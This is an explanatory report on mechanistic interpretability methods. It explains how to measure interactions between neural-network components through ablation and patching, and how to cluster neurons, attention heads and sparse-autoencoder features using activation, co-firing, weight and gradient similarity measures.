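# Clustering Network Components from Data Before Measuring Their Interactions

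## Why group a network's components before measuring how they interact?

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of many small parts arranged in layers. In the transformer, the design behind current language models, text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words). Attention heads move information from one token position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) use neurons to transform the information at each position. Both add their results to a running vector, the residual stream, which later layers take as input. The last step turns that vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how these parts produce the output. Here, a component is any unit that a researcher can switch off or replace: a neuron, an attention head, a learned feature or a piece of a weight matrix.

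Components often depend on one another. Two heads may do the same job, so that removing either one changes little but removing both does great damage. Or one head may produce information that is useless unless a second head processes it. Measuring each head's effect separately will mislead in both cases. Testing components in combination addresses this, but soon takes too much computation to be practical. To reduce the computation, researchers can cluster components by how they behave on data, treat each cluster as a single unit, and measure interactions between the units.

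### Ablation, patching and the value function

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, its average over a dataset, or some other baseline, while the rest of the network runs as usual. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) chose the average for their image-recognition networks because it blocks the information passing through a unit while preserving the mean of the signal sent to the next layer.

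Activation patching is a closely related technique that takes the replacement value from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs both prompts, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one internal activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves toward "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. The technique is also called interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes.

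The value function gives all such experiments a common notation. For any set S of components, v(S) is the model's score when the components in S are intact and all others are ablated. The score can be accuracy, a logit, or the margin between a right and a wrong answer. An attribution is a number that measures how much one component contributed to an output. The simplest attribution is the drop in score when only that component is ablated. Many researchers approximate this drop with gradients, which give estimates for all components from a single backward pass.

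### Interaction as a second difference

Suppose that a model scores 0 with everything ablated, 1 with only component A intact, 2 with only B intact, and 5 with both. Separate effects of 1 and 2 would predict 3. The remaining 2 is the interaction:

v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(nothing) = 5 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 2

This is a second difference, or a difference between two differences, because it subtracts what A adds when B is absent (1) from what A adds when B is present (3). A positive value means the two parts do more together than separately, and a negative value means they overlap. The same formula works when A and B are groups of components, and it always requires four scores. Ablating one group and recording the drop uses only two of those scores, so it measures the group's effect but not its interactions.

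The interaction between two components can depend on which other components are ablated, so a measurement needs to specify this. The formula above assumes that all the others are ablated, but a researcher could equally leave them intact. Suppose any one of three heads is enough to produce the right answer, and the score is 1 if at least one survives and 0 otherwise. With the third head ablated, the interaction of the first two is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which means they are fully redundant. With the third intact, all four scores are 1 and the interaction is 0. If the task instead needs all three heads, the first two have an interaction of 0 when the third is ablated and 1 when it is intact.

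Real models behave this way too. The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI) in the small language model GPT-2. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three "name mover" heads help write the correct name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three changes the margin between the right and wrong names by only 0.28 out of 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Ablating the three together with their backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. Scores computed on the intact model largely miss the backups. The best such score separated them from other heads with an area under the ROC curve of 0.665, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing each head's effect before and after removing the three name movers raised this to 0.941.

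A single head's effect can depend on the rest of the model in the same way. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) patched one of the name movers, head 9 in layer 9, in two directions. Restoring the head's normal activation in a run on an altered prompt improved the margin by 2.575. Putting the altered activation into an otherwise normal run lowered the margin by only 0.294. The difference, −2.281, is the interaction between the head and the rest of the model. A researcher who ran only the second experiment would have ranked the head twelfth instead of first.

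Interaction values from different papers may not be directly comparable, because papers can differ in sign convention and ablation baseline. Some papers, including the two just cited, define the interaction between ablated components as joint damage minus the sum of the separate damages. This reverses the sign of the formula above, so redundancy is positive. The ablation baseline can change the size of an interaction. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) measured interactions between three groups of heads in the IOI task with both mean and zero ablation. The same pair of groups had the largest interaction under both, but its lead over the next pair was 0.750 under mean ablation and 0.413 under zero ablation.

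Interactions do not always matter. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured them directly for 184 pairs among the 30 most important neurons of one language model and 43 pairs among the top 20 of another. The sum of the interactions on each prompt correlated only weakly (0.20 and 0.18) with the shortfall left by the single-neuron effects. For that purpose, adding up the neurons' separate scores was a reasonable first approximation. The test covered only 16 prompts, and it could not have found a dormant backup because it included only neurons that already scored highly alone.

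### The Shapley value

Since a component's effect depends on what else is present, one response is to average the effect over every possible combination of the other components. The Shapley value does this. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1951 to divide the gains of cooperation among players. If we start with a fully ablated network and restore its components one at a time in random order, each component's marginal contribution is the change in v when it is restored. Its Shapley value is the average of that contribution over all possible orders.

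In the example with scores 0, 1, 2 and 5, component A contributes 1 if it enters first and 3 if it enters second, so its Shapley value is 2. B's is 3. The two values sum to the full score of 5, and each includes half of the interaction. Ghorbani and Zou adopted the Shapley value because it is the only division of the score in which a component that never changes the score gets zero, interchangeable components get equal credit, and a component's credit for the sum of two performance measures equals the sum of its credits for each. In an image classifier with 17,216 filters (the units of such a network), removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%, while removing 20 filters at random did not change accuracy.

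The Shapley value takes interactions into account, but someone who sees only the credits 2 and 3 cannot tell whether A and B cooperate or contribute 2 and 3 on their own. The Owen value, a variant for grouped components, uses only the orders in which the members of each group enter together.

### What the measurements cost

The number of combinations grows far faster than the number of components. The table compares 1,000 separate components with the same components sorted into 50 groups of 20.

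| Units tested | Pairs | Triples | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 components | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | 2^1000 (about 10^301) |
| 50 groups of 20 | 1,225 | 19,600 | 2^50 (about 10^15) |

Each pair needs one run of the model in addition to the single-component runs, so measuring every pair among 1,000 components takes about half a million runs per prompt. With 50 groups, it takes under 1,300. Measuring the interactions inside each group of 20 components as well adds 190 pairs per group, or 9,500 in all, for a total of 10,725 pairs, which is still about a fiftieth of the original number. Grouping therefore makes it practical to test pairs and triples, but 50 groups still have far too many subsets to test them all. Testing every subset is practical only with a very coarse grouping, such as ten groups, which have 1,024 subsets.

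Grouping reduces the number of measurements but loses detail. Each of the 1,225 measurements between groups combines 400 pairs of components, so together they cover 490,000 pairs. Gong and colleagues prove that when a whole set is removed, the change in another component's effect equals the exact sum of all interactions, of every order, that link the component to that set. One joint ablation therefore gives the correct total without enumerating the interactions. The measurement does not show which members produced the total, or whether large positive and negative terms cancelled within it.

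An alternative to grouping is to keep the components separate and search for the few interactions that matter. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, observe that listing all interactions of up to d components among n takes on the order of n^d terms, and that one general framework for computing interaction scores does not scale past about 20 components. Their own method runs the model with random subsets masked, fits decision trees to the results, and extracts the strong interactions from the trees. It relies on the observation that strong interactions among many components usually come with strong interactions among some of the same components, and it does worse where that fails. Applied to a language model's attention heads, it covered three layers at a time. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this takes 5,000 evaluations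 for each such set of 96 heads, in a model with 1,024. The method in that paper ignores interactions, and with 300 evaluations over the whole model it found mathematics-related heads about as well as ProxySPEX did with 500 over three layers, although ProxySPEX was limited to a tenth of its usual number of evaluations. Even so, a researcher who wants to locate important heads, and not to explain how they combine, may not need to measure interactions.

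### Groups from the architecture and groups from data

A network's architecture already groups neurons into layers and divides the weights of each attention layer into heads. These groups are convenient because they are the same for every prompt and nobody has to choose them. But training does not favor models that keep each computation within one group.

Among the IOI heads, for example, the backup heads that Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined are in layers 9, 10 and 11. Layers 10 and 11 also each contain a "negative name mover", a head that pushes the model toward the wrong name. Grouping by layer would split the backup heads into three groups and put some of them with the negative name movers, whose effects would partly cancel theirs.

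Single attention heads are also unreliable units. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, point out that large components such as heads and whole MLP layers play many unrelated roles across different texts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weight matrices of a small four-layer language model into simple pieces, trained so that as few as possible were needed on any input. The pieces in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. A head can therefore be both too large and too small a unit, since it takes part in several computations but holds only a fraction of each.

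Components can be grouped from data if their activity rises and falls together, if they fire on the same inputs, if their attributions are similar, or if they matter to the model's output on the same inputs. These groups can span layers and heads. They also depend on which prompts are in the dataset and how similarity is measured, while grouping by architecture requires neither choice.

### Learned features and attribution graphs

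Much recent work on grouping concerns learned components that do not exist in the original network. Individual neurons often respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts. A leading explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network trained to undo this mixing. It learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, under a penalty that keeps few of them active at once. Each direction is called a sparse-autoencoder feature, and many features match concepts that people recognize.

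A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and is trained to reproduce the layer's output through sparsely active features, so it approximates the layer's computation and not just the result. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When these features replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's about half the time. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add correction terms that restore the exact activations, and they hold the attention patterns fixed.

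They draw an attribution graph from this corrected copy to show how the network produced one output on one prompt. The nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the correction terms and the candidate outputs. The weight of an edge is the activation of the source feature times the strength of its connection to the target, and the weights of the edges into a feature add up to its total input. Papers on these graphs sometimes call the edges interactions, but they are direct effects of one node on another in a system made linear for the graph, not second differences, which is what this report means by interactions.

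Attribution graphs are large, so readers merge nodes into supernodes that they interpret and intervene on as one. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites a range of 600 to 5,000 features for short factual prompts. In a prompt about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", Ameisen and colleagues found three features that responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for completing the acronym, so they merged the three into one supernode. They did this grouping by hand. They also tried automatic clustering but judged that no single method covered all the groupings they needed.

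### How clustering algorithms form groups

Automatic methods usually begin with a similarity matrix, a table of how alike each pair of components is. For 1,000 components, it covers the same 499,500 distinct pairs as the interaction survey, but filling it in takes less computation. A researcher can record all the components' activations in one pass over the data and calculate every similarity from those recordings, whereas measuring each interaction requires a new run of the model.

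Agglomerative clustering starts with each component in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until only one is left. The merges form a tree, and cutting the tree at a chosen height gives a set of groups. The method needs a rule for comparing clusters that have several members. Suppose A and B have similarity 0.9, B and C 0.8, and A and C only 0.1. Single linkage compares clusters by their most similar pair of members, so C joins A and B at 0.8. Complete linkage uses the least similar pair, so C doesn't join until the threshold falls to 0.1. The same similarities can therefore produce long chains under single linkage and compact clusters under complete linkage.

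K-means starts from a fixed number of clusters, k. It places k centers among the data points, assigns each point to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It is fast, but it needs a position for every component, so similarities between components are not enough. It also tends to find compact clusters, and its results can depend on where the centers start.

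Spectral clustering turns similarities into positions that suit k-means. von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, sets out the steps:

1. Treat the components as points in a network, joined by links whose weights w are their similarities.
2. Form the Laplacian matrix L = D − W, where W holds the weights and the diagonal matrix D holds each component's total weight.
3. Compute the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each gives every component one number.
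4. Use a component's k numbers as its new position, and run k-means on those positions.

The method works because, if f assigns a number to every component, f′Lf equals half the sum, over all ordered pairs of components, of w times the squared difference between their numbers. This sum is small for eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, so strongly linked components get nearly the same number, and k-means can then separate the groups easily. Many applications use a normalized version of L, which corrects for components that have unusually many or strong links.

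None of these methods determines the number of clusters, k. In the ideal case, the network of similarities consists of separate pieces, and L has as many zero eigenvalues as there are pieces. Real data only approximate this, so one common rule is to set k to the number of small eigenvalues before a jump. Another rule uses the silhouette score, which compares each item's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and values near zero mean that the clusters are barely separated.

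In practice the choice often rests on judgment. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the making of supernodes in *ADAG*, but they set the number of clusters by hand. On questions about state capitals, their spectral method had a silhouette score of 0.07 with 16 clusters and 0.19 with 64, while k-means had −0.06 and 0.02 and put a large share of the neurons into a few oversized clusters. Part of the gap comes from the input, since the spectral method used a similarity measure designed for the task and k-means used the raw vectors. But even 0.19 is low, so these neurons do not fall into obvious groups that any sensible algorithm would recover. A different number of clusters or linkage would have given a different and perhaps equally defensible set.

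That matters because none of these criteria uses the value function. An algorithm may put two redundant heads in the same group, which hides their interaction, or in separate groups, where it appears as an interaction between the groups. The first question in the following sections is therefore how the choice of clusters affects the credit each component receives and the interactions a researcher reports. The second is whether clusters should match functional roles, such as "name mover" or "backup". Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute much of the clarity of the IOI analyses to grouping heads by role, which the original researchers worked out by laboriously knocking out whole sets of heads, and they ask whether such groups could be found automatically. The usual substitute for those knockouts is similarity in data, but two components that are similar by one measure may not be similar by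 another.

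## Which measure of similarity should decide what belongs together?

There are several reasonable ways to measure how similar two components are, some based on what activates them and others on what they do to the output. As an example, three neurons are observed on four inputs, and each neuron adds its activation to the logit of one word.

| Neuron | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Raises the logit of |
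|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | "cat" |
| B | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | "dog" |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | "cat" |

Neuron A responds to the same inputs as B but pushes the output in the same direction as C, so whether it is grouped with B or C depends on the similarity measure. No two of these neurons interact, because each logit is a sum of their separate contributions, which makes every second difference zero. High similarity alone therefore doesn't imply an interaction.

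### Correlation of activations

The Pearson correlation of two neurons is the covariance of their activations divided by the product of their standard deviations:

r = cov(A, B) / (sd(A) × sd(B))

The correlation is 1 for A and B, because B's activation is always twice A's, and −0.82 for A and C. Correlation does not reflect the scale of the activations or nonlinear relationships. It also does not use the outgoing weights, so it cannot show that A and B support different words.

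Researchers have clustered neurons by correlation for at least a decade. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starting weights and correlated the neurons within and between copies. They then ran spectral clustering on the correlations for two copies together. One cluster contained four neurons from the first copy and three from the second, all of which responded to green objects. When they matched neurons across copies using mutual information instead of correlation, which allowed them to detect nonlinear relationships, seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same. They were comparing networks and left the effect of removing neurons to future work.

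### Counting when features fire together

A sparse-autoencoder feature is zero on most tokens, so many researchers record only whether it fires. For two features, this gives a two-by-two table of counts: tokens where both fire (m11), only the first fires (m10), only the second fires (m01), or neither fires (m00). Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, define five measures from these counts:

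- Jaccard similarity = m11 / (m11 + m10 + m01)
- Dice score = 2 × m11 / (2 × m11 + m10 + m01)
- Overlap coefficient = m11 / (firings of the rarer feature)
- Simple matching coefficient = (m11 + m00) / (all tokens)
- Phi coefficient = (m11 × m00 − m10 × m01) / √(product of the two row totals and the two column totals)

Phi is the Pearson correlation applied to on/off values. Each row below lists the four cells of a two-by-two table for a made-up pair of features on 10,000 tokens.

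| Pair | Both fire | Only first | Only second | Neither | Jaccard | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, often together | 50 | 50 | 50 | 9,850 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Very frequent, unrelated | 8,100 | 900 | 900 | 100 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Specific and general | 100 | 0 | 900 | 9,000 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Rare, never together | 0 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

Jaccard ranks the very frequent pair far above the rare pair, and phi reverses the order. Two unrelated features that each fire on 90% of tokens will coincide on 81% of them by chance, which matches the count in the table. Two unrelated features that each fire on 1% of tokens should coincide once in 10,000 tokens, but the rare pair does so 50 times. Jaccard, unlike phi, doesn't correct for chance, so it can make a few features that fire almost everywhere look similar even if they are unrelated.

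A weakness of phi is that it gives rare features that never fire together a score of −0.01, which is hard to distinguish from no relationship, even though related features, such as those for "Wednesday" and "Thursday", might never fire together. The specific and general pair, which could be features for sheep and animals, has an overlap coefficient of 1 because the sheep feature never fires without the animal feature, but its Jaccard similarity is only 0.10. Simple matching is the least useful of the five measures for sparse features. It gives 0.98 to the pair that never fires together because both features are usually inactive.

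All five measures leave out how strongly the features fire and what effect their firing has, and all five require a definition of firing. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) counted a feature as active when its activation exceeded 20% of its own maximum, because maximums vary widely between features. Li, Michaud and colleagues used one fixed threshold for all features and counted two as firing together if both fired anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. Blocks that long capture a shared topic more than a shared response to a word, which suited their search for broad "functional lobes".

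### Similarity of weights and decoder directions

Cosine similarity compares two directions and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

For a sparse-autoencoder feature, the usual choice is the decoder direction, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstructed activation when it fires. In the three-neuron example, the cosine of the outgoing weights is 0 for A and B and 1 for A and C, which reverses the ranking given by correlation. The calculation uses only the weights, so it takes little compute, but it ignores whether two components are ever active on the same text and what later layers do with their contributions.

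Components with similar directions can be active in different contexts. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes a language-model neuron whose output direction has a cosine of 0.838 with the average direction of a group of other neurons. They all push toward the same vocabulary, but this neuron does so in different contexts from the others. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) presents a type of autoencoder whose features can be closely aligned as long as they do not fire on the same input. In such an autoencoder, a high cosine might indicate features that never fire together.

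A feature also has an encoder direction, which helps determine when it fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that decoder cosine is the right test for redundant features, because two encoders can be similar just because of the pressure toward sparsity. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes the opposite risk, that a feature with the correct decoder direction may almost never fire because other features win the competition to be active. In its experiments, the cosine between a feature and its target direction correlated at 0.657 with how specific the effect of ablating the feature was. Encoder and decoder similarity often agree in practice. When *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) matched the features of two autoencoders, most pairs with similar decoders also had similar encoders. Decoder cosine is a sensible way to find features that write nearly the same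 thing, but a poor way to find features that work on the same inputs.

### Upstream and downstream measures in small networks

The remaining measures use derivatives to find which small changes in the input affect a component, or how a small change in the component affects the output. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) compares both kinds with correlation. It calls a measure "upstream" if it concerns how inputs affect two units and "downstream" if it concerns how the units affect the output. The paper's four basic measures are below, where h is a unit's activation, x the input, y the vector of output logits and L the loss, the error that training reduces. Each average is over the dataset, and the absolute value is taken after averaging.

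| Measure | Similarity of units i and j | Family | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | \|average of (hi − mean)(hj − mean)\| | Upstream | Any effect on the output |
| Input sensitivity | \|average of (∂hi/∂x) · (∂hj/∂x)\| | Upstream | Any effect on the output, and joint activity that comes from different parts of the input |
| Output sensitivity | \|average of (∂y/∂hi) · (∂y/∂hj)\| | Downstream | Whether the units are active on the same inputs |
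| Loss Hessian | \|average of ∂²L/∂hi∂hj\| | Downstream | Large changes, such as a full ablation |

Each measure also has a normalized version, which divides the similarity between units i and j by √(Sii × Sjj), where Sii is unit i's similarity to itself, so there are eight methods in total. Normalized covariance is the absolute value of the Pearson correlation, so two units that always move in opposite directions count as highly similar.

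The Hessian measure is closely related to interaction, because a mixed second derivative is the second difference for very small changes. Clustering on it tends to put interacting units in the same group. But the measure describes small changes around the intact network, so it can miss a backup that matters only after an ablation. Interactions that are positive on some inputs and negative on others can also cancel in the average.

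Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They trained nine networks with each of 30 settings, which varied two penalties on large weights (L1 and L2) and dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. After discarding 21 networks with accuracy below 80%, they compared the remaining 249 with 500 untrained ones. They calculated all similarities on test images not used in training.

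The clustering search maximized a modularity score, Q. Q is the share of all similarity that lies within clusters, minus the share expected by chance given the total similarity of each cluster's members. Two equal clusters with no similarity between them would score 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. The search also sets the number of clusters, which was rarely more than six for 64 units.

Dropout raised modularity more than either weight penalty did, especially under the upstream measures and in the first hidden layer. The researchers had expected it to lower modularity by spreading each function over many units. The L2 penalty also raised the score, though they had expected it to have little effect, while L1 had a surprisingly weak effect. The number of clusters barely changed as dropout increased. They concluded that dropout had turned the units in each cluster into near-copies of one another, so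 a high Q need not mean that a network has separate modules in the engineering sense. Near-copies are also likely to be redundant, which measurements between clusters would not detect.

They then compared the cluster assignments themselves, using a score that runs from 0 when two assignments are unrelated to 1 when one predicts the other. Every comparison was within the same layer of the same network, so only the similarity measure differed. The upstream measures usually agreed with one another, as did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. Normalization made little difference on average. Agreement among the upstream measures was weak under light regularization and grew as regularization increased.

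The split between the families already existed in the untrained networks. There, a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are independent random numbers, so groups based on one have no reason to match groups based on the other. The study shows that training on this task reduced the split slightly but did not make the groups match. The split is therefore not evidence that training builds one set of modules for reading inputs and another for producing outputs. The networks were tiny by current standards, and nobody ablated the clusters to see which set better explained the computation.

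### Later evidence from language models

Later work on language models has mostly examined the distinction one feature at a time and has not repeated the comparison of clusters. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave two scores to features sampled from every layer of two Gemma-2 models. Both scores use the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among these 20. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises these 20 tokens in the model's predictions. Few features scored high on both. Input scores tended to be high and output scores near zero in the first half of the layers, and the pattern reversed in the last third. This fits the upstream and downstream split, although part of the pattern reflects a feature's depth in the network.

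Effects on the output raise a further problem, because they can change from one prompt to the next. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, define the effect of feature j in context c as

Δj(c) = logits with feature j removed − logits with feature j kept

Both runs use the autoencoder's reconstruction, so its errors do not count as part of the effect. To compare two features, a researcher can average Δ over contexts first or compare it context by context. The choice matters even in the three-neuron example, where ablating A or C lowers the "cat" logit by 0.75 on average. Their average effects are identical, but they never have an effect on the same input. In Gemma-2-2B, Hoang and colleagues found few features whose effects stayed in one direction across contexts. Features for copying or rule-following had especially scattered effects,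 which makes sense because the output depends on what the prompt asks the model to copy. Features for facts, such as the country a city is in, more often had structured effects, but usually in several directions.

Effects measured on an intact model also miss dormant components. Grouping components by these effects would separate GPT-2's backup heads from its name movers, even though both can do the same job.

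Decoder cosine is no better a guide to which features affect which. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which a feature already in the residual stream and a feature added by an MLP jointly predict a third feature, the target, after the MLP. They then ablated the MLP feature and called the effect strong if the target changed by at least two standard deviations. In Pythia-160M, 38,125 of 262,735 candidates showed a strong effect. In 88.0% of those, neither source feature had a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more with the target. When the MLP feature did have a high cosine with the target, 70.2% of candidates showed a strong effect, compared with 14.5% overall. In Gemma-3-4B, where they tested only the 30,000 top-ranked candidates, the share of strong effects without a high cosine was lower, at 53.6%.

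Droste and colleagues rank candidates by an "interaction score" that has the form of a second difference. But it compares average activations on tokens where the features happen to fire, without ablating anything. They then ablate only the MLP feature, so this step does not measure an interaction either.

### Token graphs compared with decoder directions

Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, tried a different upstream measure of similarity. They took 2,048 sparse-autoencoder features from layer 6 of GPT-2 and ran about 79,000 tokens of template-generated text through the model, including code, web addresses, emails and passages in several languages. For each feature, they drew a graph of the 30 tokens most common near its strong activations and linked tokens that often appeared close together there. They scored how similar the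 graphs' shapes were, using how often tokens co-occurred and ignoring which tokens they were, then sorted the features into ten clusters with k-means.

Each feature was labeled by whether its common tokens were mostly symbols, mostly letters, mostly digits or a mixture. A cluster's purity is the share of its features that have the cluster's most common label.

| Basis for clusters | Overall purity | Purity of letter-dominated clusters |
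|---|---|---|
| Token graphs | 0.760 | 0.516 |
| Decoder cosine | 0.754 | 0.000 |
| Token counts | 0.854 | 0.749 |

The 0.000 means only that no decoder-based cluster had letters as its most common label. The overall figure of 0.754 appears to be the share of features labeled as symbols, which is what a single cluster containing everything would score. The token graphs scored exactly the same when the researchers removed all the links. If 0.754 is that share, the full graphs improved on no clustering by less than one percentage point. Plain token counts did much better, but they had an advantage because the labels themselves come from the common tokens.

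The agreement between the clusterings is a more useful result. On the adjusted Rand index, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the graph clusters scored 0.002 against the decoder clusters and 0.208 against the token-count clusters. The graph and decoder measures are both plausible, yet they sorted the same features into essentially unrelated groups. The purity figures cannot show which groups are better for studying the model's computation, because they describe the surface form of text and the experiment included no ablations.

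### How the dataset changes the groups

Every measure here except cosine similarity of weights depends on the data the researcher runs through the model. Suppose one feature responds to court cases and another to Latin phrases. In 10,000 tokens of legal text, each fires 100 times and they fire together 80 times, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.67. In 10,000 tokens of biology, the court feature fires twice, the Latin feature fires 100 times, and they fire together once, so the similarity is 0.01. Pooling the two samples gives 0.37, and a different mixture would give another value, even though the model is the same.

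Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, separate two reasons for features to fire together. The features may jointly represent one concept, or they may represent different concepts that often appear in the same text. Features that fire almost everywhere add a third source of apparent similarity. Their remedy is the Ising model, borrowed from physics, which gives every pattern of firing a probability:

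p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jij si sj + Σ hi si)

Here si is +1 if feature i fires and −1 if it does not. The term hi accounts for how often feature i fires, and the coupling Jij measures the link between features i and j after controlling for all the others. A strongly negative coupling also counts as a link, so features for different days of the week can be grouped together even if they rarely fire together.

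They compared five measures on nine features from Llama-3.1-8B, three each for colors, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-firing (how often one feature fires given that the other does) separated the three concepts most clearly. Decoder cosine and Pearson correlation did not recover them. The test is very small, and the couplings come from one body of text, so two concepts that nearly always appear together in that text will stay linked. This problem can begin before clustering. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions, an autoencoder cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in its training data.

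The amount of text also matters. Among pairs of GPT-2 features in two neighboring layers, Balcells and colleagues found that at least 96% were active together ten times or fewer in 2 million tokens, and 86% in 10 million. Expanding the sample to 100 million tokens changed the correlations by only 0.00019 on average. But nearly all the correlations are close to zero, so this average is weak evidence that the few large ones, which determine the clusters, are stable. They also found that a feature's correlation with a feature in the next layer only weakly predicted the effect of ablating it.

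Some groupings stay similar when the data changes or is controlled for. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across 46 tasks, those from the same cognitive domain share neurons in Qwen2.5-32B even after controls for how similar the prompts are in meaning. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues recomputed their graph clusters on generated Python code and got an adjusted Rand index of 0.944 against the originals. This was a fairly easy test, because their original text already included Python and their graphs leave out token identity. A harder test would compare clusters from two kinds of text with little in common, such as legal documents and chat logs.

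## How are sparse-autoencoder features grouped by firing together?

A sparse autoencoder often spreads one concept over several features. One way to collect these features is to group those that fire together. The groups researchers have built range from a few features for one country to half of a 16,000-feature dictionary.

### Splitting and absorption

The number of features for a concept depends partly on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary. A small autoencoder may have one feature for galaxies, while a larger one trained on the same text has separate features for spiral and dwarf galaxies. Researchers call this feature splitting. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* by matching each feature in a larger autoencoder to the feature with the most similar decoder direction in a smaller one. Some features were almost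 the same in both autoencoders. Others fired on only some of the documents that activated their match, as splitting predicts. Some had little in common with their closest match, which suggests that the smaller dictionary didn't cover the concept.

Absorption is a different problem, in which a specific feature switches on while a more general one switches off (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026, *Beyond a Bag of Features*). For example, the word "sheep" should activate both a sheep feature and a general animal feature. But training penalizes active features, so the autoencoder can activate one fewer by building the animal direction into the sheep feature, which leaves the animal feature off for some of the animals it should cover.

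Absorption makes related features harder to find by counting how often they fire together. In a sample with 100 sheep tokens, the animal and sheep features would fire together 100 times without absorption. With complete absorption they would never fire together, so the counts would provide no direct evidence for grouping them.

### The feature-family algorithm

O'Neill and colleagues looked for groups with a general "parent" feature and several specific "children". They trained autoencoders on embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole texts, of 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. Their algorithm has seven steps:

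1. Keep only features that are easy to interpret. One language model labels each feature, and a second uses the label to predict which unseen abstracts activate it. The predictions must score at least 0.8 on two measures of accuracy.
2. For each pair of features, count the abstracts on which both fire, and divide by the number on which feature i fires: Cij / (fi + ε). The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero.
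3. Discard values below 0.1.
4. Build a maximum spanning tree, which connects the features through the strongest links available without forming loops.
5. Point each link from the feature that fires more often to the one that fires less often.
6. Start from each feature with no incoming link and run a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before returning for the next. The features it reaches form a family.
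7. Remove the parents and repeat, for three rounds in total, to find smaller and overlapping families. Drop near-duplicates, meaning families whose shared members make up more than 60% of their combined membership.

In a made-up example, a "galaxies" feature fires on 1,000 abstracts, "spiral" on 100 and "dwarf" on 80. Each table entry is the share of the row feature's abstracts on which the column feature also fires.

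| | Galaxies | Spiral | Dwarf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | – | 0.095 | 0.076 |
| Spiral | 0.95 | – | 0.04 |
| Dwarf | 0.95 | 0.05 | – |

Only the two values of 0.95 pass the threshold. They link each specific feature to "galaxies", so the search returns all three as one family. Jaccard similarity is low for such pairs of specific and general features, and would be only 0.09 for "galaxies" and "spiral". However, because of the division in step 2, a feature that fires on 20% of all abstracts will exceed the threshold with every unrelated feature by chance alone.

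To check the families, O'Neill and colleagues reordered the co-occurrence matrix so that each family formed a block on the diagonal. They then divided the average value inside the blocks by the average outside. They did the same with a second matrix that accounts for how strongly the features fire. A third ratio compares how often children fire with their parent to how often they fire with one another.

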